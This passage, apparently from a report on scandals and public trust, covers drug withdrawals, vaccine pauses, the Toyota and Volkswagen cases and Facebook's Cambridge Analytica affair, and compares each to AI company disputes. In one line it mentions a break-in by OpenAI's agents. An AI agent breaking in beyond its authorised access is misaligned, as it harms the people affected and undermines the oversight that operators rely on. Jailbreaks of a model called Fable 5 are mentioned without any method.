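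Pfizer's Celebrex, a rival that worked in the same way as Vioxx, lost sales instead of gaining them from Vioxx's withdrawal. In December 2004 a trial linked high doses of Celebrex to heart attacks too, and its sales fell from $3.3 billion in 2004 to $1.7 billion in 2005. Pfizer withdrew a related drug, Bextra, in April 2005 at the FDA's request. Much of this large spillover was reasonable, because drugs that act on the body in the same way may share the same dangers.

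### Confidence before and after the vaccine pauses

Surveys asked the same question in the same countries before and after the vaccine pauses, a comparison that most AI disputes lack. In March 2021 most European governments suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of rare blood clots. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, said that the benefits far outweighed the risk, and most of those governments resumed vaccination within hours.

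YouGov asked people in several countries how safe they thought the vaccine was. The table combines YouGov's *Perceived safety drops substantially in France, Germany, Spain and Italy* with its later polls, *Pfizer and Moderna vaccines seen as safe across all nations studied* and *Vaccine safety* (2021).

| Share who thought AstraZeneca's vaccine safe, 2021 | February | Mid-March | Mid-April | June |
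|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 59% | 38% | 54% | 56% |
| Italy | 54% | 36% | 48% | 34% |
| Germany | 43% | 32% | 34% | 46% |
| France | 33% | 23% | 23% | 29% |
| Denmark | not asked | 42% | 25% | 26% |
| Britain | 81% | 77% | 78% | 74% |

Confidence fell by 10 to 21 points in the four countries that suspended the vaccine and had a February reading. It recovered almost completely within a month in Spain, but took until June in Germany. Italian confidence was also recovering until June, when an 18-year-old died after a dose and the government restricted the vaccine to people over 60. It then dropped below its March level. Danish confidence fell sharply in April, when Denmark permanently stopped using the vaccine, and stayed low.

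The bad news continued after suspensions ended, because several governments brought the AstraZeneca vaccine back with age limits that reminded people of the clots. In Britain, which never suspended the vaccine, perceived safety changed little. That does not prove that suspensions caused the loss elsewhere, since the vaccine was partly a British achievement and many Britons had already had it. People can also think a vaccine is safe and still prefer another. The share of British adults who would choose AstraZeneca over other vaccines fell from 24% in late March to 17% in April, according to King's College London.

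A YouGov poll of 1,500 Americans provides a cleaner test because it happened to be under way on 13 April 2021, when federal agencies recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six women had developed blood clots. Of those who answered before the announcement, 52% thought the vaccine safe, compared with 37% of those who answered afterwards. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since a gap of more than about 10 points would be unusual even if only 100 people had answered after the news.

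The agencies lifted the pause after ten days. YouGov found that confidence in the vaccine had risen to 45% by 8 to 11 May, and in early June it was 47%. Americans had regained about two-thirds of the lost confidence in eight weeks, most of it in the first four. The remaining 5-point gap is small enough that it could be due to chance, so it is hard to say whether it was a lasting loss.

### One vaccine or all of them

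Neither pause reduced the perceived safety of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in YouGov's polls. That fits the experiments on algorithms, in which spillover nearly vanished once people learned that the systems had little in common. By 2021 people knew the vaccines by name and had heard their merits compared for months. Celebrex and Vioxx were too similar for people to separate them in the same way.

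Hamel, Lopes and colleagues (2021) found in the *KFF COVID-19 Vaccine Monitor* that, among Americans not yet convinced to get vaccinated, the share worried about serious side effects rose from 70% in March to 81% in April. Over the same period, the share of all adults who had been vaccinated or wanted to be as soon as possible rose slightly, from 61% to 64%. The pause seems to have increased worry among people who were already hesitant without stopping the vaccination campaign.

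Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, surveyed 56,193 unvaccinated American adults in the weeks around the pause, with different respondents each day. The share who were hesitant rose by 0.7 points a day before the pause and by 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. Part of the rise may have occurred because eager people kept getting vaccinated and leaving the group.

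Salmon and colleagues also asked people how the news had affected them. Of the unvaccinated, 48% said it made them less willing to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and 43% said the same of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. The second figure may overstate the spillover, because people who already disliked vaccines could have answered this way to express that dislike.

Reactions to the pause differed with trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), one of the two agencies that ordered it. Among people who trusted the CDC, 47% said the pause increased their trust in the system for monitoring vaccine safety and 13% said it made them less likely to trust it. Among people who did not trust the CDC, the figures were 19% and 52%. PR Newswire's *New Poll* reports that in a poll for the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, 53% of respondents saw the pause as an example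 of rigorous monitoring and 29% saw it as a sign that the vaccines might be unsafe.

### Can an expert regulator restore confidence?

*Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden, 2022) used a survey that was under way in and around Luxembourg when the European regulator made its announcement. It compared people who answered shortly before 5 p.m. on 18 March with those who answered shortly after, and estimated that willingness to be vaccinated rose by almost 50 points.

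The regulator's statement probably did help, but by much less than 50 points. The estimate rests on about 130 people who answered close to the announcement, and the plausible range runs from 21 to 83 points. Respondents had found the survey through social media and local websites. Governments also brought the vaccine back at nearly the same moment, so nobody can separate the effect of the statement from the effect of that decision. In Germany and France, YouGov found almost no recovery in the vaccine's perceived safety a month later. *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, which used data on more than 35,000 people in 28 European countries, concluded that the AstraZeneca controversy had contributed relatively little to hesitancy overall, which makes a 50-point rebound across the continent unlikely.

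### Openness about drawbacks

In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), Petersen, Bor and colleagues tested whether authorities should admit a vaccine's weaknesses. According to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, they ran experiments with more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later. Some participants read vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine, while others read specific descriptions of either its good or its bad features.

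People who read messages that were open about a vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered their trust. An authority that expects to need the public's cooperation again may therefore do well to be open about drawbacks, even if fewer people get vaccinated now. The experiments measured trust right after people read the messages, so they could not show how long the extra trust lasts.

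In a British experiment described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, readers found messages that balanced a vaccine's benefits and risks as trustworthy as messages designed to persuade. Readers who were neutral or negative about the vaccine found the balanced messages slightly more trustworthy.

Anthropic was similarly open when it warned about jailbreaks at Fable 5's launch. But Petersen and colleagues measured trust in health authorities, which do not profit from vaccines. People may take a company's warning as legal cover, or as a boast about how powerful its product is. On the other hand, admitting a flaw loses a company sales, which should make its admission more believable than a health agency's. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with an AI company as the speaker, though it would be easy to do.

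### What AI companies can and cannot borrow

People can't see the danger of a rare blood clot or a jailbreak for themselves, so they must rely on somebody with better information. What the company knew, and when, therefore matters as much as the danger itself. The officials' account would make the Fable 5 dispute similar to the Vioxx case, on a much smaller scale. Anthropic's account makes it closer to the vaccine pauses, after which confidence in the product mostly recovered in some countries but not in others.

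Drug regulators also decide whether a product can be sold, an authority that no American agency has over AI models. The FDA had authorised Johnson & Johnson's vaccine before it went on sale, and when the FDA and the CDC lifted the pause, the FDA had reviewed the cases and could say what it had found. Drug companies therefore seldom defy the FDA, although Sarepta, an American maker of gene therapies, briefly did in 2025. When the government lifted its export control on Fable 5, most people could not have known whether Anthropic had fixed the model, the danger had been small all along, or the politics had changed.

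Regulators can also count blood clots. Six cases had been found among the nearly seven million Americans who had received Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, a rate of a little under one in a million, which anyone can compare with the risk of dying from COVID-19. A jailbreak has no such rate. Anthropic and the officials could agree on exactly what the method unlocked and still disagree about whether it was dangerous, because they would have to guess who might use it, for what, and how much harm those people could have done without it.

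## Car recalls and the Volkswagen emissions scandal

Carmakers recall vehicles so often that economists can study hundreds of cases at once. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, registered 743 recalls covering more than 34 million vehicles in 2019, according to van den Bijgaart and Cerruti's *The Effect of Information on Market Activity*. Carmakers seldom refuse a recall the regulator wants, though Chrysler initially refused to recall some Jeeps in 2013. Cars are also resold, so economists can see how much buyers will pay for a brand in trouble.

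### How economists estimate the cost of a recall

Economists estimate how much a recall reduces a car's sales using difference-in-differences, the same method that separates a dispute's effect on trust from everything else happening at the time. They subtract the change in a similar car's sales from the change in the recalled car's sales over the same period. As with comparisons to a rival AI company, the result is misleading if the recall itself sent buyers to the similar car or scared them away from it.

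Van den Bijgaart and Cerruti avoided the problem by using the Dutch register of about nine million vehicles. They compared recalled cars with unrecalled cars of the same version, which had the same chassis and engine but might, for example, have been built in a different factory. Owners were less likely to sell a recalled car in the first six months, but the effect then disappeared or reversed. Asking prices did not change measurably. This design isolates the effect of the defect but can't detect damage to the brand, since the unrecalled cars are the same brand.

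To measure a recall's effect on share prices, economists estimate how the company's shares normally move with the market and attribute any departure from that around the announcement to the recall. If the shares usually track the market but fall 2% on a day when the market rises 1%, the recall cost shareholders 3%. Part of that loss is the expected bill for repairs and lawsuits, and only the rest can reflect lost reputation.

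Economists in the 1980s estimated the total loss from a recall at about twelve times its direct costs. But across 201 US recalls between 1980 and 2016, the average change in share prices was too small to distinguish from chance. *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior* (Bromiley and Marcus, 1989) examines the argument that falling share prices punish makers of defective cars enough to make further regulation unnecessary. That argument is hard to defend if investors barely react to the typical recall.

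The effects of recalls vary widely around the average. *The Dynamic Impact of Product-Harm Crises on Brand Preference and Advertising Effectiveness* (Liu and Shankar, 2015) studied 359 recalls from 1997 to 2002, using a model in which people's preference for each brand can change over time, separately from the effects of price and advertising. Buyers reacted more strongly when the recall got more media attention, when its consequences were more severe, and when they had thought highly of the brand's quality. Advertising for the recalled model and for the maker's other models also became less effective.

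Evidence is mixed on how quickly a company should act. *Recall Campaign Timing* (2025), which covers US recalls from 2010 to 2015, found some advantage in waiting longer than competitors but also a sales advantage in going first. It found that taking a long time to resolve a recall did harm.

### Toyota: sound cars, doubtful management

In November 2009 Toyota began recalling cars that could accelerate without the driver intending it. The company blamed floor mats that trapped the pedal and pedals that stuck. The recalls eventually covered more than nine million vehicles worldwide. In late January 2010 Toyota stopped selling several models in the United States, and on 24 February its president, Akio Toyoda, apologised to a congressional committee.

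Gallup and CBS News polls taken within a week of the apology found that most Americans still believed in Toyota's ability, but many doubted its integrity. In Gallup's *Americans, Toyota Owners Still Confident in Toyota Vehicles*, 60% said the cars were safe and 61% said they had not lost confidence in them. In CBS News' *Poll* (2010), 81% thought Toyota would be able to fix the problems, but 49% said its management was hiding something and only 27% thought it was mostly telling the truth.

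These polls can't show whether the apology helped, because neither pollster published earlier results for the same questions. There is some evidence against apologising in advertisements. In an analysis of online discussion of car recalls, Abhishek Borah and Gerard Tellis found that such advertisements hurt both the apologising brand and its rivals by drawing attention to the crisis, according to the University of Washington's *Social media amplifies damage of product recalls to firms' rivals, too* (2015). In Kim and colleagues' experiment, an apology for incompetence generally worked better than a denial, but all the participants had already heard the accusation, whereas an advertisement also reaches people who haven't.

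People's stated intentions varied with the question. CBS News found 49% of Americans less likely to buy a Toyota, while Gallup found that 17% of people planning to buy or lease a car had ruled Toyota out because of the recalls. The Gallup figure is more useful and still large, since it amounts to about a quarter of those who would otherwise have considered a Toyota.

Used-car prices suggest a much smaller reaction. Robert Hammond, an economist at North Carolina State University, compared the resale prices of recalled Toyotas with those of similar cars from other makers. The recalled cars lost about 2%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the gap had closed by January 2010, according to NC State's *Toyota Recalls Made No Dent On Their Brand* (2012). Hammond chose used cars because new-car sales also reflect promotions and new models.

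Oddly, however, the small dip ended before the news was at its worst, when Toyota halted sales and the hearings took place. Price guides used by car dealers recorded larger losses in 2010. Auto Remarketing's *Edmunds Says Used Toyota Values Down about 4.5% from Before Recall* reported a 4.5% loss relative to the market, and Auto Remarketing's *NADA Used Car Guide Expects Used Toyotas to Continue Moderate Price Declines* reported that the Camry had lost about 10% of its price competitiveness at auction since January. Rental companies were selling off Camrys and Corollas at the time, which explains part of the drop. Hammond's estimate would also be too low if buyers had become warier of the Hondas he used for comparison.

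Toyota's reputation took much longer to recover than its prices.

| Measure | Loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Used-car prices (Hammond) | About 2%, possibly chance | Complete by January 2010 |
| US market share | Camry sales down 20% in one 2010 news report | 17.6% of the market in March 2010, with the help of discounts |
| YouGov's daily brand rating | Lost first place among carmakers in 2010 | Most improved US brand of 2011, still not first |
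| Harris reputation score | 10 points by early 2011 | 5 points by December 2011, 2 more a year later |

Harris Interactive's *Google Ranks Highest on Corporate Reputation* (2011) reported the ten-point fall in Toyota's score. Loyalty360 (2012) reported the first part of the recovery, and Ardmore Toyota (2013), a dealer's blog, reported the second. By then Toyota had the best reputation of any carmaker in the ranking, but its score was still about 3 points below its 2010 level. The YouGov ratings come from the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota, Goldman Sachs, BP made big gains in brand image in 2011* (2012).

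The people who suspected a cover-up were right. In March 2014 Toyota admitted that it had misled American consumers about the defects and agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a criminal investigation. In Harris's surveys of the public, Toyota fell from 19th in 2013, when the list was probably shorter, to 63rd of 100 companies in late 2015. The admission may have contributed to the drop, but Toyota had also recalled many more cars by then, including for dangerous airbags.

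Audi fared worse than Toyota after it recalled cars over similar acceleration complaints in 1986. Using the same method, Hammond found that Audi prices fell by more than 16% over six months. Audi's US sales did not pass 40,000 again until 1998, according to WardsAuto's *History Indicates High-Profile Defects Don't Always Sink Sales*, though a new luxury tax and a recession also hurt sales of European cars in those years.

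Hammond concluded that a well-established reputation protects a company. That seems to conflict with Liu and Shankar, who found that buyers punish brands more when they expect better quality. Both could be true if people who have driven Toyotas for twenty years weigh the news against their own experience, while people who know a brand mainly by its promise of quality have little else to go on. If so, Anthropic would be vulnerable in a safety scandal, because it is known for promising caution and most Americans have never used its products. But Hammond compared only two companies, in different decades, so this is only a reasonable guess.

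### Volkswagen: a deliberate deception

Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. US regulators made this public in September 2015. It was an integrity failure because the software was deliberately written to do this. The cars were no more dangerous to their drivers than before, so buyers who turned away were reacting mostly to the dishonesty, or to the prospect that repairs would make the cars perform worse.

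Volkswagen's reputation score fell from 75.21 to 54.75, the lowest of the 100 companies that The Harris Poll (2016) ranked. The component that includes trust, admiration and respect fell by more than 25 points. The overall loss was twice Toyota's, as one would expect if people judge dishonesty more harshly than carelessness. But Harris surveyed people about Volkswagen only two to three months after the news broke, and about Toyota almost a year after the hearings, so some of the difference may be because Toyota had more time to recover.

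A year later, Volkswagen was among the most improved companies, according to The Fiscal Times' *The 10 US Companies With the Best Reputations*. Its social responsibility score had risen 7.9 points to 57.7, which Harris still classed as poor, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen, a Dutch sustainability news site. The gain was well under half of the 20 points it had lost.

Volkswagen's sales recovered faster worldwide than in the United States, where the scandal began. By the company's own count, the Volkswagen group delivered about 9.9 million vehicles in 2015, slightly fewer than the year before, and a record 10.3 million in 2016, which made it the world's largest carmaker. China, its biggest market, accounted for much of the recovery, and Volkswagen sold hardly any diesel cars there. In the United States, sales of the Volkswagen brand fell from about 349,000 in 2015 to 323,000 in 2016 and did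 not pass the 2015 figure until 2018. They had already been falling before the scandal.

Van den Bijgaart and Cerruti summarise two studies that found used diesels also lost value. In Germany, more owners put Volkswagen diesels up for sale and asked less for them. In Israel, resale prices and the number of resales both fell.

### What a recovery in sales shows

A company's sales can recover even when trust in it has not. Toyota's market share rebounded in March 2010 because of discounts. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Toyota recall having big impact on company's reputation* reported that Toyota had dropped from first to third in a customer-loyalty survey and from first to sixth in a study of perceived quality. In a Bloomberg poll that month, four in ten Americans said they would definitely not buy a Toyota.

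Used-car prices are a better test because the maker can't discount a car it has already sold, but they mostly show whether buyers trust the car. Someone who thinks Toyota's managers lied may still pay full price for a Corolla because she knows Corollas last and the dealer will replace the pedal for free. Toyota's resale prices held up while half the public thought its management was hiding something. Sales and prices therefore recover when people believe a product works again, and reputation scores recover more slowly because they also include judgments of character.

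Forgetting is a less convincing explanation. In 1990, used American cars still sold for about 5% less on average than comparable Japanese ones, although American makers had improved their quality since the early 1980s. Buyers evidently remembered poor cars for years. They may forget a news story faster than a breakdown, but Toyota's incomplete recovery in the Harris survey suggests that some people remember the news for at least three years.

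### Whether rivals lose or gain

In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence that one company's dishonesty can hurt innocent competitors. They compared US sales of the other German makers, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, with those of makers from other countries, before and after the Volkswagen scandal. They also built a model of how buyers choose between cars to put a value on the change in reputation. They estimated that buyers valued the other German makers' vehicles at $2,057 less on average, and that this made the makers' annual sales 34.6% lower than they would otherwise have been. This does not mean that actual sales fell by a third.

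The scandal affected BMW and Mercedes-Benz in three ways. Some buyers thought less of German cars in general and others avoided diesels of any make, which hurt both companies. Others switched from Volkswagen to another German make, which helped them. The damage to reputation was the largest effect. Its exact size is less certain, because Bachmann and colleagues' estimate of the loss rose from 105,000 vehicles worth $5.2 billion in an earlier version of their paper to about 166,000 worth $7.7 billion in a later one.

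This result is somewhat at odds with the laboratory work on spillover. Longoni and colleagues found that people generalised less from a brand's failure than from an algorithm's, and linked this to people blaming the brand's managers. Volkswagen's managers were to blame for the software, yet the damage spread to other German carmakers. Buyers may have reasoned that if one German maker could not make its diesels clean without cheating, the others probably couldn't either. They would have been partly right, since Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz cars, agreed in 2020 to pay about $1.5 billion to settle US claims that it had also cheated on diesel emissions.

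Reputation surveys of the same companies gave different results. *Scandal Impacts Auto Industry Reputation* (2016), in Communicate magazine, reports that BMW kept first place among carmakers and Daimler scored above 80 out of 100, while Volkswagen's score fell sharply. The results may differ because the survey was global, while Bachmann and colleagues studied American car buyers. People may also still admire BMW but value a German car slightly less.

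Researchers disagree about ordinary recalls. Borah and Tellis (2016), in *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media*, tracked online discussion of 48 car models from Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler, and used earlier talk about some cars to predict negative talk about another. A Toyota recall increased complaints about Honda and Nissan, whose cars had nothing wrong with them, and reduced complaints about Chrysler. Such talk cost a company not involved in the recall an average of $7.3 million in market value over six days, a tiny amount for a carmaker. A best-seller's recall also hurt smaller rivals more than a smaller rival's recall hurt the best-seller.

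Giannetti and Srinivasan (2021), in *The cloud and its silver lining*, found the opposite for rivals from the same country. A recall hurt other models of the same brand but helped these rivals. They studied monthly US sales of 124 cars from 2006 to 2015, when there were 559 sizeable recalls. They reasoned that someone who gives up on a Toyota Camry still wants a similar car and buys a Honda Accord. Rivals that advertised heavily gained less, perhaps because people thought they were exploiting someone else's misfortune. After Toyota's recalls, a Honda executive told dealers not to act "in a predatory way".

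Giannetti and Srinivasan's data cover more brands and many more years than Borah and Tellis's, so they are a better guide to how an ordinary recall affects sales. Borah and Tellis are more informative about what people suspect in the first days. Opinion polls after Toyota's recalls gave mixed results. Quality Magazine reported a survey of about 300 households in which 38% thought less of Toyota but only 15% thought less of Japanese imports in general. Shin, Richardson and Soluade (2014), in *Assessing sales loss from automobile recalls*, found that Honda's and Toyota's market shares moved similarly and inferred that consumers saw the two companies alike. But the 2011 earthquake in Japan disrupted production at both companies, which could also explain the similarity.

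Whether rivals suffer seems to depend on what buyers think the companies have in common. A sticking pedal seems to be one company's problem, while cheating on diesel emissions made people doubt diesel technology and Germany's reputation for engineering. The break-in by OpenAI's agents resembles the diesel case, because people could reasonably suspect that any developer's agents might do the same. Borah and Tellis's finding about best-sellers suggests that the break-in would hurt Anthropic more than a similar incident at Anthropic would hurt OpenAI, which is much better known. Their finding about Chrysler suggests that developers outside the United States could benefit.

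OpenAI's Pentagon deal was more like a recall of a single model. It was one company's choice, people who disliked it still wanted a chatbot, and Claude was a close substitute from a company that had just refused similar terms. Giannetti and Srinivasan's results would predict Claude's gains in the following days.

A competitor can also benefit from a safety dispute when its own product has a similar flaw. After the Toyota recalls, General Motors offered incentives to buyers who wanted peace of mind, although some of the brands it advertised used the same accelerator pedal as Toyota (Fang, Astvansh and colleagues, 2024). Anthropic said in June that other developers' models had weaknesses like Fable 5's. If that was true, any customers who switched to those developers for safety got models with similar weaknesses.

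## Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

Many Facebook users distrusted the company for years but kept using its product because their friends, photographs and local groups were all there. They could not switch to a competitor the way drivers who lost trust in Volkswagen could buy a Ford.

### What came out in March 2018

In March 2018 the *New York Times* and the *Observer* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. An academic had collected the data through a personality quiz. About 270,000 people took the quiz, but Facebook at the time also let apps gather information about users' friends. In April, Facebook acknowledged that up to 87 million people were affected (Vanian, 2018, *Facebook Is the Least Trusted Major Tech Company*).

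Facebook had known since 2015 that the academic had passed the data on. It told Cambridge Analytica to delete the data but did not tell the users. Letting apps collect too much could pass for carelessness, a competence failure, but not telling users for more than two years looked like an integrity failure. Facebook's leaders then said nothing for five days after the story broke, according to PR News' *Just 41% of Americans Trust Facebook to Obey Laws*. Ferrin and colleagues' experiments suggest that this silence was a poor response to either accusation. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then apologised in full-page newspaper advertisements and before Congress.

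### How far trust fell

The Ponemon Institute, which studies privacy, asked 3,000 US users whether "Facebook is committed to protecting the privacy of personal information", in a study for the *Financial Times* described by AdNews. The share who agreed fell from 79% in 2017 to 27% after Zuckerberg's testimony in April 2018.

The 2018 figure is believable, but the 2017 one looks too high. According to Fox News, Larry Ponemon, the institute's chairman, said people used to give Facebook high scores because they spent so much time on it. If so, the earlier answers partly measured habit rather than trust, and the 52-point fall is larger than the actual loss of trust.

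A Reuters/Ipsos poll provides a second measure of trust from 21 to 23 March, days after the story broke, but there is no earlier poll to compare it with. GearBrain's *Majority of Americans do not trust Facebook to obey privacy laws* reports that 41% of 2,237 respondents trusted Facebook to obey privacy laws, well below the figures for other technology companies. If Facebook had been level with Google before the scandal, it would have lost about 21 points. In mid-October, the Harris Poll asked more than 2,000 adults a similar question for *Fortune* magazine.

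| Company | Trusted to obey privacy laws, March 2018 | Trusted with personal information, October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 41% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 60% | 40% |
| Google | 62% | 41% |
| Amazon | 66% | 49% |

The October question was more demanding, and every company scored lower on it, so the drop from 41% to 22% is not a trend. The gap between Facebook and the others is more useful. Facebook trailed the average of the other three by 22 points in March and 21 in October, a larger gap in proportion to their lower October scores. Americans had evidently not forgiven the company after seven months, and it had given them little reason to, having admitted in September that hackers had taken the emails and phone numbers of up to 30 million users.

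The other companies' reputations did not seem to suffer along with Facebook's. In the October poll, 48% of respondents said they viewed Facebook more negatively than six months earlier, compared with 10% for Amazon and 7% for Microsoft. People are bad at remembering their past opinions, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

### What users did

Pew Research Center surveyed US adults between 29 May and 11 June 2018 and found that, in the previous 12 months, 54% of Facebook users had adjusted their privacy settings, 42% had taken a break of several weeks or more, and 26% had deleted the app from their phone. Overall, 74% had done at least one of these things.

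These figures are weak evidence of a response to Cambridge Analytica, though many people read them that way. More than nine of the 12 months came before the scandal, and nobody knew how many people did such things in an ordinary year, as Engadget (2018) pointed out. People who delete the app can also reinstall it or use Facebook in a browser. Consumer Reports asked more directly and found that only one in ten account holders had stopped using Facebook after learning about the scandal.

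Even that figure is hard to find in Facebook's own count of its users.

| Year | Revenue | Daily users worldwide, December | Daily users in the US and Canada, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $40.7 billion | 1.40 billion | 184 million |
| 2018 | $55.8 billion | 1.52 billion | 186 million |
| 2019 | $70.7 billion | 1.66 billion | 190 million |

Facebook had about 185 million daily users in the United States and Canada throughout 2018. If a tenth had left for good, the total would have dropped by about 18 million. Most of the people who said they had stopped must have come back, used Facebook rarely to begin with, or been replaced by new users. Growth in North America had stalled before the scandal, and Vanian noted that a large share of the population was already on Facebook, so it is unclear whether privacy worries kept the total flat.

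Europe was the only region where Facebook's daily users fell. They dropped from 282 million in early 2018 to 278 million in the autumn, then returned to 282 million by December. Facebook attributed the dip to the EU's new data protection law, which took effect in May and required it to ask users for consent again.

Revenue is an even worse guide to public trust than usage, because Facebook's users pay nothing and its advertisers care mainly about how many people see their ads. Revenue growth slowed from 47% in 2017 to 37% in 2018 and 27% in 2019, but a company of that size would have slowed at some point anyway. The share price fell 19% in one day in July 2018 after the company warned of the slowdown. In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion over its handling of privacy, about 7% of that year's revenue.

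### Why people stayed

Two experiments help to explain why so many people used Facebook despite distrusting it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 US Facebook users in autumn 2018, around the time only 22% of Americans said in a Harris poll that they trusted Facebook with their data. They asked how much money each person would need to deactivate their account for four weeks, and the median answer was $100. They then randomly chose some of the people who had asked for lower amounts and paid them to deactivate.

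People who deactivated freed up about an hour a day and reported being slightly happier. Several weeks after they were free to return, they used the Facebook app 22% less than people who had not been paid to leave, and they valued it less than before. This suggests that habit was part of what kept people on Facebook, and a scandal alone rarely breaks a habit. The experiment recruited through Facebook ads, so it left out anyone who had already quit in disgust.

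The other reason is that leaving is much less attractive when everyone else stays. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. On average, students wanted $47 to give up Instagram, which Facebook has owned since 2012, for four weeks while others kept using it. But they would have paid $10 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to give it up together. For TikTok the figures were $59 and $28. Students like these use a product every day that they would rather did not exist, so their use doesn't show that they are satisfied with it, let alone that they trust it.

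Students depend unusually heavily on what their classmates do, so the effect is probably weaker among older Facebook users. Instagram is another complication, because a person who left Facebook for it in 2018 was still using a service owned by the same company, perhaps without knowing it.

### The reputation that did not recover

The Harris ranking covers Facebook's reputation over a longer period than any of the privacy polls. According to Amazon, which came first in the 2018 ranking, that year's survey ran from 11 December 2017 to 12 January 2018, so it ended before the Cambridge Analytica story broke. Facebook ranked 51st, up from 66th a year earlier, according to *Amazon maintains top brand reputation, Apple and Google reps dip* (2018). Its reputation had been improving even though the public already knew that Russian operatives had used the platform to influence the 2016 election.

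*Tesla and Facebook Corporate Reputation Rankings Plummet* (Reisinger, 2019) reports that Facebook fell 43 places to 94th in the next ranking. Cambridge Analytica was only one cause. *Facebook's reputation is sinking fast* (Axios, 2019) also lists security breaches, election misinformation and accusations of bias against conservatives, and two surveys a year apart cannot separate their effects. According to the same article, there was no sign that masses of users were deleting their accounts.

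Facebook then stayed near the bottom, placing between 96th and 98th in all six rankings from 2020 to 2025. Its score out of 100 was 58.1 in 2019, according to Business Insider, and 60.3 in 2025, according to *In America, Only One Brand Is Worse Than Trump* (Drerup, 2025). Facebook therefore gained about two points in six years, whereas Toyota, within two years of its recalls, won back about seven of the ten points it had lost.

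Facebook's place in the ranking barely changed after its second major scandal. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. They showed that the company knew from its own research that Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health, especially girls' feelings about their bodies. In October Haugen told a Senate committee that the company put profit before safety. Facebook renamed itself Meta later that month.

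The Harris Poll surveyed people for its *2021 Reputation Rankings* (2021) in April, before any of this. Facebook ranked 98th that year and 97th the next, according to Axios' *Tech firms' big trust gap* (2022). Schweitzer and colleagues suspected that a second betrayal would do far more damage than a first. Facebook's ranking is evidence against this, though a company in 98th place has little room to fall. Bayes' rule also predicts that a second betrayal would have a small effect. The voter whose belief in a company's honesty dropped from 63% to 3% when he caught it lying can lose only 3 more points the next time.

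Facebook's usage still did not follow its reputation. 24/7 Wall St.'s *This Is the American Company With the Worst Reputation* (2021) reported, as the documents were coming out, that Facebook had over 2 billion people on its network and a stock-market value close to $1 trillion. Facebook's daily users fell for the first time at the end of 2021, by about a million, and Meta's shares lost a quarter of their value in a day. Meta blamed competition from TikTok. Daily users reached 2 billion a year later.

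### Meta in 2026

The Haugen disclosures have hurt Meta far more in court than in the rankings. After an investigation that followed the newspaper reports, dozens of states sued in 2023, accusing the company of deliberately designing features that addict children and hiding them from the public. On 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial in California, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026), published the same day, put the total at up to $18 billion and the number of states at 48.

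Meta also accepted a cap on the time children can spend on its apps, no push notifications during school hours, and stronger age checks. It described these changes as "building on our longstanding efforts" (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Parents may not give Meta much credit for them. Gillespie and Dietz argue that controls restore more trust when a company adopts them voluntarily, but Meta agreed to these in the middle of a trial. Florida's attorney general refused to join the settlement because it was not tough enough. New Mexico had already won its own case, in which a jury set a penalty of $375 million and a judge added $567 million.

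The settlement is one of the largest in the history of state consumer protection, but it equals only about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue. That revenue was $201 billion, about five times Facebook's revenue in 2017, the year before the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

Meta's reputation score rose by 4.1 points in 2026, according to Day's *What the Data Say*. This would put it at about 64, still within the range that Harris calls poor. The rise may have little to do with Meta itself. Eight of the ten companies that improved most had been among the 20 lowest-scoring in 2025, so something was raising the scores of unpopular companies in general. Axios notes that Harris changed its scoring in 2026 and dropped the questions on values and good causes, where Meta had ranked last. If the score were a plain average of the nine ratings Harris used in 2025, dropping that one would have added only about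 0.7 points, so the new method probably explains at most a small part of the rise. Harris finished its survey in early March, months before the settlement, and Americans still rated social media companies poorly that summer.

### Whether chatbots are easier to leave

Chatbots are easier to leave than Facebook because a chatbot works just as well if none of your friends use it. Many people also use two chatbots already, so they can leave one by switching to the other. This may be why ChatGPT's uninstalls jumped within a day of OpenAI's Pentagon deal, a quicker and more visible reaction than anything in Facebook's figures for 2018.

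Steady use of a chatbot after a scandal is therefore somewhat better evidence of trust than steady use of Facebook was, but it is still weak evidence. Habit keeps people on chatbots too, and users who never type anything private have little reason to care whether the company is honest. Leaving will probably get harder as chatbots gain access to people's email and files. An AI company caught in a deception in 2026 might lose some customers quickly, but one caught in 2030 could, like Facebook, keep nearly all its users even though hardly anyone believes what it says.

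## Earlier companies that refused a government demand

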